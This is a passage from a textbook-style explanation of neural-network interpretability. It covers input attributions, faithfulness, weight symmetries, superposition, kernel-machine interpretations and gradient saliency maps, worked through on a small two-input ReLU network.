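# Explaining trained neural networks through their inputs: saliency maps, SHAP, Grad-CAM and the gap between weights and inputs

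## Inputs, parameters and what an explanation is asked to do

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, which then hold everything the network has learned. An image classifier can have millions of them, with nothing to indicate what each one does. But someone who asks why a classifier classified a photograph as a boat usually wants to know which parts of the photograph affected the result, and how much. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods to answer this question.

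Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, says networks need this extra analysis because their computations are long and hard to follow, and because their inputs are very small things, such as pixels, that mean little individually. Older statistical models often combined a few variables, like age or heart rate, by a simple rule. Still, a person can look at an array of pixels or read a sequence of words. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, contrast these readable domains with the abstract vectors inside a network, which people can't inspect in the same way. Most explanations are therefore given in terms of the input.

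### How a network computes and learns

A model can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the list of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as pixel brightnesses, word counts or measurements. The input space is the set of all possible inputs, with one dimension per feature. The parameter space is the set of all possible parameter settings, and a trained model is one point in it. The two spaces can have very different numbers of dimensions. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels, so its input space has 784 dimensions. The simplest classifier for it, which the textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* describes, has 7,840 weights and 10 biases, so its parameter space has 7,850 dimensions.

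A feedforward network consists of layers of units. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the unit's activation. The weights and biases are the network's two kinds of parameter. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

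Image networks often use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of activations is the filter's feature map. Each weight multiplies a different pixel at each position, so it doesn't correspond to any particular pixel.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. With two classes and logits of 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.73. If the second logit falls to 0, that probability rises to 0.88, although the first logit has not changed. A class can therefore gain probability merely because the evidence for other classes has weakened, which is why *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*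 (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits instead.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on examples with known answers. Gradient descent computes the parameter gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this, usually many thousands of times. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. A forward pass computes and stores the values at every layer, then a backward pass starts from the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer.

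The backward pass can continue past the first layer of weights to the input. With the parameters fixed and a logit in place of the loss, it gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the logit changes as each input feature changes. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the parameters on fixed examples, whereas most explanation methods keep the parameters fixed and measure how the output depends on the input.

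### Where weights and inputs match

For one kind of model there is no gap to bridge. A linear classifier has no hidden layer, and its score for a class is

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wd·xd + b.

In a linear model, each weight belongs to exactly one feature. If feature x3 rises by one unit, the score changes by w3, whatever the other features are. Simonyan and colleagues use this case as their motivation, since the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel for the class. The 784 weights for one Fashion-MNIST class can also be viewed as a 28 by 28 image, a kind of template for the garment.

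Even a linear model's score can be explained in two ways. A feature's weight gives the effect of changing that feature, while the weight times the feature's value gives the amount the feature adds to this particular score. A pixel with a large weight and zero brightness therefore has a large effect if changed but adds nothing to the score. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), practitioners regularly inspect the products of weights and feature values when they debug linear models.

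The weights match the model's computation, but they need not match where the information lies in the data. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two features. The first is the quantity of interest y plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, -1). If y is 0.5 and the noise is 2, the features are 2.5 and 2, and the model correctly outputs 0.5. The second feature's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, yet on its own the feature carries no information about y. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls such a feature a "suppressor". Its weight of -1 correctly describes how the model uses it, but can mislead someone trying to find where the signal is.

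Linear models trade some accuracy for readability. A bright pixel in a clothing image may be part of a sleeve, a collar or a handbag strap, and one can tell which only from the neighbouring pixels, but a linear model gives it the same weight in every image. The chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* reports about 84% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST for the linear classifier and about 87% for a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

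### What one hidden layer changes

Adding layers breaks the match between inputs and weights only if an activation function separates the layers. The course notes *Neural Networks* show that without one, two linear layers in a row collapse into a single layer whose weights are the product of the two weight matrices, so each input still has one overall weight.

In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output, a hidden unit is active when its sum is positive, and it passes that sum on. Otherwise it outputs zero. For a given input, the overall weight of feature i is the sum, over the active units, of the weight from feature i into the unit times the weight from the unit to the output. Which units are active depends on all the features together. The network is therefore a patchwork of linear models, each valid in its own region of input space, and a feature's overall weight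 can change from one region to the next even though the parameters stay the same.

The smallest useful example has two inputs and one hidden unit:

f(x1, x2) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2).

Both weights into the hidden unit are -1, and its bias is 1. The output weight is -1 and the output bias is 1. The formula simplifies to min(1, x1 + x2), so the network adds its inputs and caps the sum at 1. The network comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show how some explanation methods fail when an output has levelled off. The following chapters apply every method to the network's output at the input (1, 0.5). The table gives that point and the three others that matter most for the comparison.

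| x1 | x2 | Sum inside the hidden unit | Hidden activation | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Without the ReLU, the function would be x1 + x2, and each input would have an overall weight of 1. At the input (1, 0.5), the products of weight and input would be 1 and 0.5, which add up to the output of 1.5. With the ReLU, the output is 1, so the sum of those products is 0.5 too high. Both overall weights are 1 where x1 + x2 is below 1 and 0 where it is above 1, as it is here. The five parameters are the same in both regions, so x1 has no single overall weight that could be read from them.

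Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* compares hand-picked weights with learned ones on a small logical task. The network takes three true-or-false inputs, x, y and z, and must output y if x is true and z otherwise. Two hidden units are enough, and with hand-picked weights their jobs are obvious, since one detects "x and y" and the other detects "z and not x". Gradient descent found a different solution, with eleven parameters such as 2.47, -2.74 and 0.0000236. It is accurate to within 1%, but its workings are odd. When only z is true, both hidden units output zero and the output bias of 4.95 alone pushes the answer to 0.99, so z affects the answer by switching a unit off. Poole and Mackworth find even this network hard to explain, and add that another training run can give quite different weights. Part of the reason is that many settings of the parameters compute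 the same function.

Weights in the first layer are a partial exception, since they act directly on the input. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) gives the example of AlexNet, an image classifier whose 96 first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide, large enough for a person to recognise patterns in them. Deeper filters act on feature maps that have passed through activation functions, so a picture of their weights may mislead.

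### Three questions about one output

The question "Why did the model output this?" can mean at least three things, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

Someone may want to know what would change the output. At (1, 0.5), a small change to either input has no effect, because the inputs sum to 1.5 and the output only starts to fall once the sum drops below 1. Montavon and colleagues point out that this question is narrow, since for a car detector the answer shows what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. Gradient saliency maps answer the question for single pixels. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* groups them with Grad-CAM, which uses feature maps to score coarser regions of an image.

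The question may instead be what produced the output, compared with some reference. This reference is called the baseline, an input (or a distribution of inputs) that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by analogy with ordinary blame, in which people implicitly compare an outcome with what would have happened without the thing they hold responsible. For the two-input network the baseline will be (0, 0), where the output is 0, so the explanation must account for a rise of 1. The first input alone would have produced the whole rise, and the second alone would have produced half of it. Integrated gradients and SHAP use different rules to divide the credit between them and will give different numbers. The table and the formula fully specify this network, so the disagreement comes from the rules rather than from ignorance about the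 model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach the same view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, their survey of such methods: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

Third, a person may want to know what the model has learned in general, across all inputs. The two-input network's rule is to add the inputs and cap the sum at 1. No single explanation at (1, 0.5) contains that rule, and because small changes there don't affect the output, an explanation could even suggest that the network ignores its inputs. Simonyan and colleagues used separate methods for general and single-input explanations of a classifier with 1,000 classes. They showed what the network had learned about a class by starting from a blank image and adjusting its pixels until the class score was high, and they computed a separate map for an individual photograph to show what mattered in it.

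### Attribution and faithfulness

Most of the methods ahead produce an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per input feature, representing how much each feature counted in one prediction. For the two-input network, it is a pair of numbers. For an image, it has one number per pixel, and when drawn as a picture it is a saliency map. Sundararajan and colleagues include a baseline in their formal definition, but here the term also covers methods that don't use one. An attribution is only one kind of explanation. Sarpong and Commey list others, such as similar examples from the data or a description of what would have had to be different for the prediction to change, and they warn against reading an attribution as a claim about causes in the world outside the model.

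Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two properties strictly separate. They imagine a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending because the explanation beside it sounds sensible. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when a language model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the more convincing highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So neither human approval nor better human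 performance is evidence of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Measuring how often it fails, and on which inputs, is more useful than finding a single failure.

That is hard to measure. In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must give the applicant the principal reasons, and if a model made the decision, the reasons must reflect what the model did. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine this case and argue that "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" leaves several choices open, including which changes to the input a test should try and how it should combine the results.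 They prove that three published measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a lender's choice of measure partly determines which explanation will pass.

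## Why a trained network's weights cannot be read one by one

A trained network's weights and biases together determine every output, and anyone with a copy of the model can print them. Reading the weights would be enough to explain a linear classifier, but in a network with hidden layers, a single weight usually has no fixed meaning on its own. The five-parameter example from the previous chapter is large enough to show why.

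### Different weights, same function

In the two-input network, multiplying the hidden weights (-1, -1) and the hidden bias of 1 by 10 gives (-10, -10) and 10, and dividing the output weight of -1 by 10 gives -0.1. These changes leave the network's output the same at every input, because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive number α. At the input (0, 0.5), for example, the sum inside the hidden unit is now 10 - 5 = 5 instead of 0.5. Multiplying 5 by the new output weight gives -0.5, and adding the output bias of 1 gives 0.5, as before.

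The two networks behave identically, although a reader judging by size alone would think the hidden weights matter ten times as much in the second. The rescaling preserves only the product of the weight into the unit and the weight out of it, here (-10) × (-0.1) = 1, which a reader cannot work out from either weight alone.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this kind, called parameter space symmetries. Another is reordering, where swapping two hidden units, along with all the weights attached to them, changes the parameters but not the function. A layer of d units has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), so a layer of 512 units has 512!, more than 10^1166. Reordering works with any activation function, but scaling needs one like ReLU and fails for S-shaped functions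 such as tanh. In a tanh network, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged.

Other architectures allow even more changes to the weights that leave the output the same. The attention layers in large language models relate the words of a text to one another using a query matrix and a key matrix. Only the product of the two matrices affects the result, so one can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and compensate in the second, which can change every entry of both. Even in the linear Fashion-MNIST classifier, adding the same 784-pixel pattern to all ten class templates shifts the ten logits equally, so softmax gives the same probabilities. A bright patch in the template for "coat" therefore affects the probabilities only through its difference from the same area in the other nine templates.

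Symmetry is the mildest of the obstacles, because reordering only changes the units' labels and a convention can remove the scaling, for example by rescaling every unit until its incoming weights have length one. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) cites a 2020 proof by Rolnick and Kording that, under certain conditions, one can recover a ReLU network's parameters from the function it computes, up to order and scale. Their approach uses the boundaries in input space where units switch on or off, because the slope of the output changes there. The two-input network has one such boundary, the line x1 + x2 = 1. This line and the side on which the output is flat determine the hidden weights and bias up to a common positive factor.

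Researchers are still studying how widely this works. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of parameter settings where the network's function determines the parameters up to the order and scaling of the hidden units. They also constructed a region where no unit is superfluous but the parameters can vary in ways other than reordering and rescaling without changing the function. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), there is no known general description of which parameter settings are equivalent for networks with more than one hidden layer.

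Recovering weights is not the same as understanding them, of course. The recovered list is as hard to read as the original. Explanations in terms of the input can at least avoid the symmetry problem, provided they depend only on the function. The input gradient, for instance, is the same for both versions of the two-input network. (Two training runs can also produce equally accurate networks that compute different functions, and then the attributions may differ too.)

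### A weight's effect depends on the input

The first hidden weight of the original two-input network is -1. At the input (1, 0.5), any value of -0.5 or lower would give the same output, because the hidden unit would stay off. At (0, 0.5), the weight has no effect at any value, because it is multiplied by zero. At (0.3, 0.2), raising the weight by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.03. How important this weight is therefore depends on the input.

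In larger networks, a weight's effect also depends on units in other layers. For example, a Fashion-MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each has 256 × 256 = 65,536 paths from one pixel to one class score. Each path contributes the product of its three weights if both of its hidden units are active, and nothing otherwise. A weight between the two hidden layers therefore affects the class score only for images that activate both units it connects, and the size of its effect depends on the other weights along the path. Each hidden layer has 2^256 conceivable on-off patterns, about 10^77, although any real dataset produces only a tiny fraction of them. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the link between parameters and activation patterns remains poorly understood, even mathematically.

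The difficulty largely goes away for a single input. Once the pattern is known, one backward pass adds up all 65,536 paths for every pixel. Context is therefore a much greater obstacle to interpreting the weights in a way that holds for all inputs than to explaining one prediction.

### Units that respond to several things

Weights are hard to read one by one partly because many hidden units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, have the same problem, and some representations in language models seem to extend over several layers. Early research on image networks had roughly assumed that each unit stood for one recognisable thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this assumption to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the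 individual nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system.

Suppose a unit responds to both dog snouts and car wheels. Its weight to the class "dog" then passes on evidence from wheels as well as snouts, and other weights have to cancel the contribution from wheels. Reading that weight alone as "snouts count towards dog" would therefore be only partly correct at best.

One hypothesis is that training produces such units because networks have more to represent than they have units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word superposition for a network that represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. These properties, called "features" in this literature, are things like the presence of a curve or a mention of a particular person, rather than single pixels or measurements. Each property corresponds to a direction in the space of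 the layer's activations. A layer of m units has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than m properties, some of their directions must overlap. Reading off one property then picks up part of another, which is called interference.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two properties, A and B, share one hidden unit. Each property is either absent (0) or present (1), and the hidden unit, which has no ReLU, stores h = A - B. So h is 1 if only A is present and -1 if only B is. Two output units can recover both properties, since ReLU(h) gives A and ReLU(-h) gives B. The scheme fails only if A and B are both present, because they cancel and both outputs are zero.

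Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how rare the properties are. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, both occur together with probability p². Both outputs are then wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Reserving the unit for A and always treating B as absent gives an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. The ReLU is essential because a linear readout cannot account for more than half of the variation in either property, no matter how rare they are.

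Elhage and colleagues tested whether gradient descent finds such arrangements on its own. They generated artificial inputs in which each property was absent with a chosen probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1, and trained small networks to compress these inputs into a few hidden dimensions and reconstruct them. With two hidden dimensions and five properties of unequal importance, all usually present, the network represented the two most important properties as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. With five equally important properties, each present only 5% of the time, it represented all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

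The pentagon's geometry determines how much the properties interfere with one another. If the directions have length one, a property at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 for its two neighbours and -0.81 for the other two. The output ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative bias can remove the small positive ones. Networks without the output ReLU never stored more properties than they had dimensions. In another experiment, with two properties and one dimension, the network switched abruptly between ignoring a property, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it the whole dimension as rarity and importance changed gradually.

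These experiments prove that trained networks can use superposition, but not that large networks do, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, says the toy models prompted many attempts to untangle superposition in real ones. But superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and finding polysemantic units is not enough to confirm it.

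Shi and colleagues give two reasons for that caution. First, suppose two properties lie along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one unit. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both properties, although the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. Second, polysemantic units can arise by accident. Random starting weights may tie several properties to the same unit, and training can preserve that link even in a layer wide enough to give every property its own unit.

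The cause of polysemanticity makes little difference to someone reading individual weights, because the weights attached to a polysemantic unit serve several purposes either way. It matters more for the remedy, because a change of coordinates would undo a rotation, but no choice of m axes can separate more than m properties. Researchers have therefore started to look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful units, and some now split the weights into parameter components, which a later chapter covers.

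### Weights as a running sum over training examples

The way gradient descent builds up the weights explains a good deal about what they can and can't reveal. Let z be the sum inside one first-layer unit, so z = w1·x1 + ... + wd·xd + b. The loss L depends on the weight wi only through z, and z changes by xi when wi changes by one. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to wi is δ·xi, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. This δ is the unit's error signal, which backpropagation delivers from the layers above. A plain gradient step with learning rate η therefore makes the change

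new wi = old wi - η·δ·xi.

In words, the unit's incoming weights change by minus the learning rate times the error signal times the input.

For example, suppose the two-input network takes one training step on the input (0.3, 0.2), with target 1, a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. The sum inside the hidden unit is 1 - 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.5, so the output is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5. This is 0.5 below the target, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is -0.5. Multiplying this by the output weight, -1, and by the ReLU's slope, which is 1 because the unit is active, gives δ = 0.5. The first hidden weight changes by -0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = -0.015 and the second by -0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = -0.01, so the hidden weights move from (-1, -1) to (-1.015, -1.01). The same step moves the hidden bias to 0.95, the output weight to -0.975 and the output bias to 1.05. The new output at (0.3,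 0.2) is about 0.618, which is closer to the target.

Over many steps, the changes add up:

final weights = starting weights - η·(δ1·x1 + δ2·x2 + ... + δT·xT),

where xt now stands for the whole input vector at step t and δt for the error signal at that step. Apart from their random starting values, the weights into a first-layer unit are thus a weighted sum of training inputs. If training uses several examples per step, each term is an average over them.

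The training data can't be read off the weights, because a sum doesn't determine its terms. The change of (-0.015, -0.01) could equally have come from one step on (0.6, 0.4) with an error signal of 0.25, or from two separate examples, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2), each with an error signal of 0.5. The error signals also depend on every other parameter at that step, and they are zero whenever the unit is off. In deeper layers the same rule holds with the activations of the layer below in place of the input, so those weights accumulate quantities that don't correspond to pixels or words.

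### Networks as kernel machines

A single training step that corrects the output at one input also changes the output at others. To a first approximation, the change at another input x depends on the similarity between the parameter gradients at x and at the training input, measured by their dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. At the training input (0.3, 0.2), the parameter gradient of the output is (-0.3, -0.2, -1, 0.5, 1), with entries for the two hidden weights, the hidden bias, the output weight and the output bias. At (0, 0) it is (0, 0, -1, 1, 1), and their dot product is 2.5. Multiplying this by the learning rate and the shortfall of 0.5 gives a predicted change of 0.125 in the output at (0, 0).

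| Input | Dot product with the gradient at (0.3, 0.2) | Predicted change in output | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2) | 2.38 | 0.119 | 0.118 |
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The output at (0, 0) moves slightly more than the output at the training input, so similarity in this sense differs from closeness in input space.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up such changes over the whole of training. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that keeps training examples and compares each new input with them by means of a similarity function, the kernel. Its output is

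a1·K(x, x1) + ... + am·K(x, xm) + b,

where x1 to xm are now the m training examples and each coefficient ai says how much example i counts. (Some versions apply a further function to the result.)

If the learning rate is vanishingly small, training follows a smooth path through parameter space. The output at x then changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all parameters, of the output's derivative times the speed of that parameter. Gradient descent sets each speed to minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, and the loss is a sum over training examples. Each example therefore contributes one term to the rate of change, which is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that example's output, times the dot product of the output's parameter gradients at x and at that example. Adding up these terms along the path gives the formula above. K is the accumulated dot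 product, which Domingos calls the path kernel, each ai is a weighted average of the negative loss derivatives for example i, and b is the output of the untrained network.

Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a "superposition" of the training examples, by which he means a sum of their gradients. This use of the word is unrelated to the sharing of dimensions described earlier. He thinks the result makes deep networks much easier to interpret.

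That seems too optimistic. An ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients, but in Domingos's formula both aᵢ and b depend on the input x, as he acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer to leave the formula as a sum along the training path, without averaging the loss derivatives into coefficients. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that real training takes finite steps and doesn't follow the smooth path closely, which introduces significant errors. Their version is exact for finite steps. It follows the gradient at the new input continuously during each step while holding the training gradients fixed. For classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss and the same initial output for every input, they derive a single kernel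 machine with constant coefficients. Computing it requires the network's weights at every step of training, which few people save.

The theorem also assumes a differentiable model and updates that use the whole training set at once. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends it to training on random batches and to common optimisers such as Adam, at ordinary learning rates. The extended result applies to the expected output, with an error proportional to the learning rate, and its smoothness assumption excludes ReLU.

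Even the exact versions don't make individual weights readable. They explain an output through training examples rather than parts of the input. Each example contributes one term, and each similarity depends on all the parameters together.

### Weights that keep a meaning

Weights in the first layer are easier to interpret. They are largely sums of training inputs and can be readable as images, like the AlexNet filters in the previous chapter. Individual units a little deeper in the network can also be easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues mention that many units in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 correspond to single properties, such as curves, whereas such units seem rare in large language models.

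A person could instead choose weights that carry out a known procedure, but ordinary training may not reach or preserve them. Courtois and colleagues tried this on a task in which a network receives the boundary points of a shape along a line of pixels and must fill in the interior. A simple rule solves the task: a pixel is inside if the number of boundary points up to it is odd. They computed weights that carry out this rule exactly. Narrow versions of their network never reached an exact solution from a random start, even with careful tuning of the training settings, but did so when training began very close to the computed weights. Wider versions succeeded from a random start, but small changes to the architecture, such as a larger filter, made them fail too.

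In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) call the general problem the "algorithmic alignment gap". Even when researchers design an architecture so that its layers match the steps of an algorithm, training can leave the parameters with no clear relation to that algorithm. To avoid this, they start from weights with a known meaning and limit how far training moves them.

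They tested it on textures, using the scattering transform, an established method of image analysis. The transform applies wavelets (small wave-like filters for particular scales and orientations), takes the magnitudes of the results, repeats these steps and averages over the image. This produces statistics that describe the texture. Zhang and colleagues built a convolutional network whose starting weights compute this transform exactly, then trained it with a penalty on the squared distance between the current and starting parameters.

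When training data was very scarce, the resulting network was more accurate on four image collections than all the alternatives tested, including the same architecture with random starting weights. With more data, an alternative that keeps the wavelets fixed and learns how to combine their outputs was more accurate on MINC-2500. This collection consists of photographs of materials and is the least texture-like of the four. The distance penalty improved accuracy and preserved the link to the algorithm, and the trained filters still looked like wavelets.

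Zhang and colleagues say only that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation, and distance in parameter space is an imperfect measure of how much a network's meaning has changed. The two versions of the two-input network compute the same function, although they are about 15.6 apart in parameter space. A tiny change to a bias, on the other hand, can switch a unit on or off for some inputs. The method also needs a suitable algorithm to start from. Statistical descriptions of texture go back to the 1960s, but it is hard to name anything comparable for recognising a boat.

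## Gradient saliency maps

A gradient saliency map is an image of the gradient of a class score with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes this gradient from the same intermediate values as the parameter gradient, so the map is exactly related to the weights, but it gives little information about any single weight.

### One backward pass, two gradients

The first layer of a network computes z = Wx + b, where the matrix W has one row per hidden unit and one column per input feature. Let d be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to z, the counterpart of the previous chapter's error signal δ, which used the loss. One more multiplication gives each gradient:

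parameter gradient = d·xᵀ

input gradient = Wᵀ·d

For the weight Wji, which leads from feature i into unit j, the parameter gradient is dj·xi. For feature i, the input gradient is W1i·d1 + W2i·d2 + ..., with one term per hidden unit. Multiplying this sum by xi turns each term into Wji·dj·xi, which is the weight times its own parameter gradient. Adding up over all features gives

sum of (input × input gradient) = sum of (weight × weight gradient),

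where the right-hand side runs over all the first-layer weights.

In the two-input network at (0.3, 0.2), the hidden unit is active and d is the output weight, -1. The gradient with respect to the two hidden weights is therefore (-0.3, -0.2), and multiplying by the weights (-1, -1) and summing gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The input gradient is (1, 1), and multiplying by the inputs and summing also gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

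The two sides agree feature by feature here because each input has only one weight. In a convolutional layer, each weight multiplies many pixels, so only the totals agree. A Fashion-MNIST network with 256 hidden units has 200,704 first-layer weights, and the input gradient reduces them to 784 numbers. Each number combines the effects of 256 first-layer weights and all the layers above them. If a pixel raises the score through one unit and lowers it equally through another, its gradient is zero, as it is for a pixel the network ignores.

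The rescaling in the previous chapter doesn't change the input gradient, but it shrinks the gradient for the hidden weights to (-0.03, -0.02) when those weights become -10. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tests whether conclusions drawn from parameter gradients, such as which weights to remove, still hold after changes of this kind.

### From a class score to a map

Baehrens and colleagues proposed explaining predictions by input gradients in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). For a two-class classifier, their explanation is the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input being explained. A large entry marks a feature that influences the decision, and its sign shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers that probability. Classifiers that output only a label have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so for these Baehrens and colleagues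 first fitted a smooth estimate of the class probabilities.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to deep image classifiers, using a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They used the input gradient in two ways. One was the search for a picture of a class c, which the first chapter mentioned. It adjusts a blank image I to maximise

S(I) - λ·‖I‖²,

where S is the logit for class c, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how strongly the search avoids extreme pixels. Each step moves the pixels, rather than the weights, along the gradient. At the end they added the average training image, because they had subtracted it from the training data. The results show several aspects of a class jumbled together in one picture.

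To explain a single photograph I₀, they approximated the logit near it by a linear function, the first-order Taylor expansion:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the input gradient at I₀.

The gradient, w, acts as the weights of a linear classifier that is valid only for images close to this photograph. One backward pass computes it. Each pixel of a colour image has three entries in w, one per colour channel, and its brightness in the map is the largest of their absolute values. A pixel with entries of 0.2, -0.9 and 0.1, for example, has a brightness of 0.9. Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten such maps, computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

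Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a bright spot can mean that brightening the pixel would either raise or lower the score. The sign is valuable in other fields. Weather forecasters have long computed the same quantity, which they call adjoint sensitivity, to see how a forecast depends on the initial conditions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that researchers can use signed gradients to choose experiments, such as deepening a low-pressure system to see whether a learned weather model responds with stronger winds. It also checks gradients on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection with known equations, and finds that they rank the variables in the order expected from those equations.

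Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects, although the network had learned from image labels alone. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in a map as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background. They then used GraphCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, to divide the photograph by colour, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They did this for each of the network's five most likely classes.

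In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The same team's 2012 entry, which used older techniques and full supervision on the same dataset, had an error rate of 50.0%. The 2013 winner, which had trained on bounding boxes, had an error rate of 29.9%.

So the gradients contained information about where objects were. But the colour segmentation also contributed to the results, and Simonyan and colleagues added it because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. Locating objects is also a poor test of faithfulness. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly in the challenge.

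### Flat regions

At the input (1, 0.5), the two-input network's hidden unit is off, so d is zero and the input gradient is (0, 0). This gradient is correct for small changes but doesn't explain why the output is 1, because it gives neither input credit for an output that would be 0 without them. This failure is called saturation. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a general property of the method, because a feature can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero wherever the function is locally flat.

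Multiplying the gradient by the input is another common attribution method. At (0.3, 0.2) it gives the sensible answer (0.3, 0.2), but it still gives zero wherever the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, covered in the next chapter, avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

### Grainy maps and SmoothGrad

Gradient saliency maps of photographs usually look like scattered dots concentrated loosely around the object. Smilkov and colleagues suggested in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the derivative of a class score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances in input space, so that its value at one exact image is partly an accident. They regarded this as plausible rather than established. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy and average the results:

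SmoothGrad(x) = average over n copies of the input gradient at x + noise.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel value range worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies changed little.

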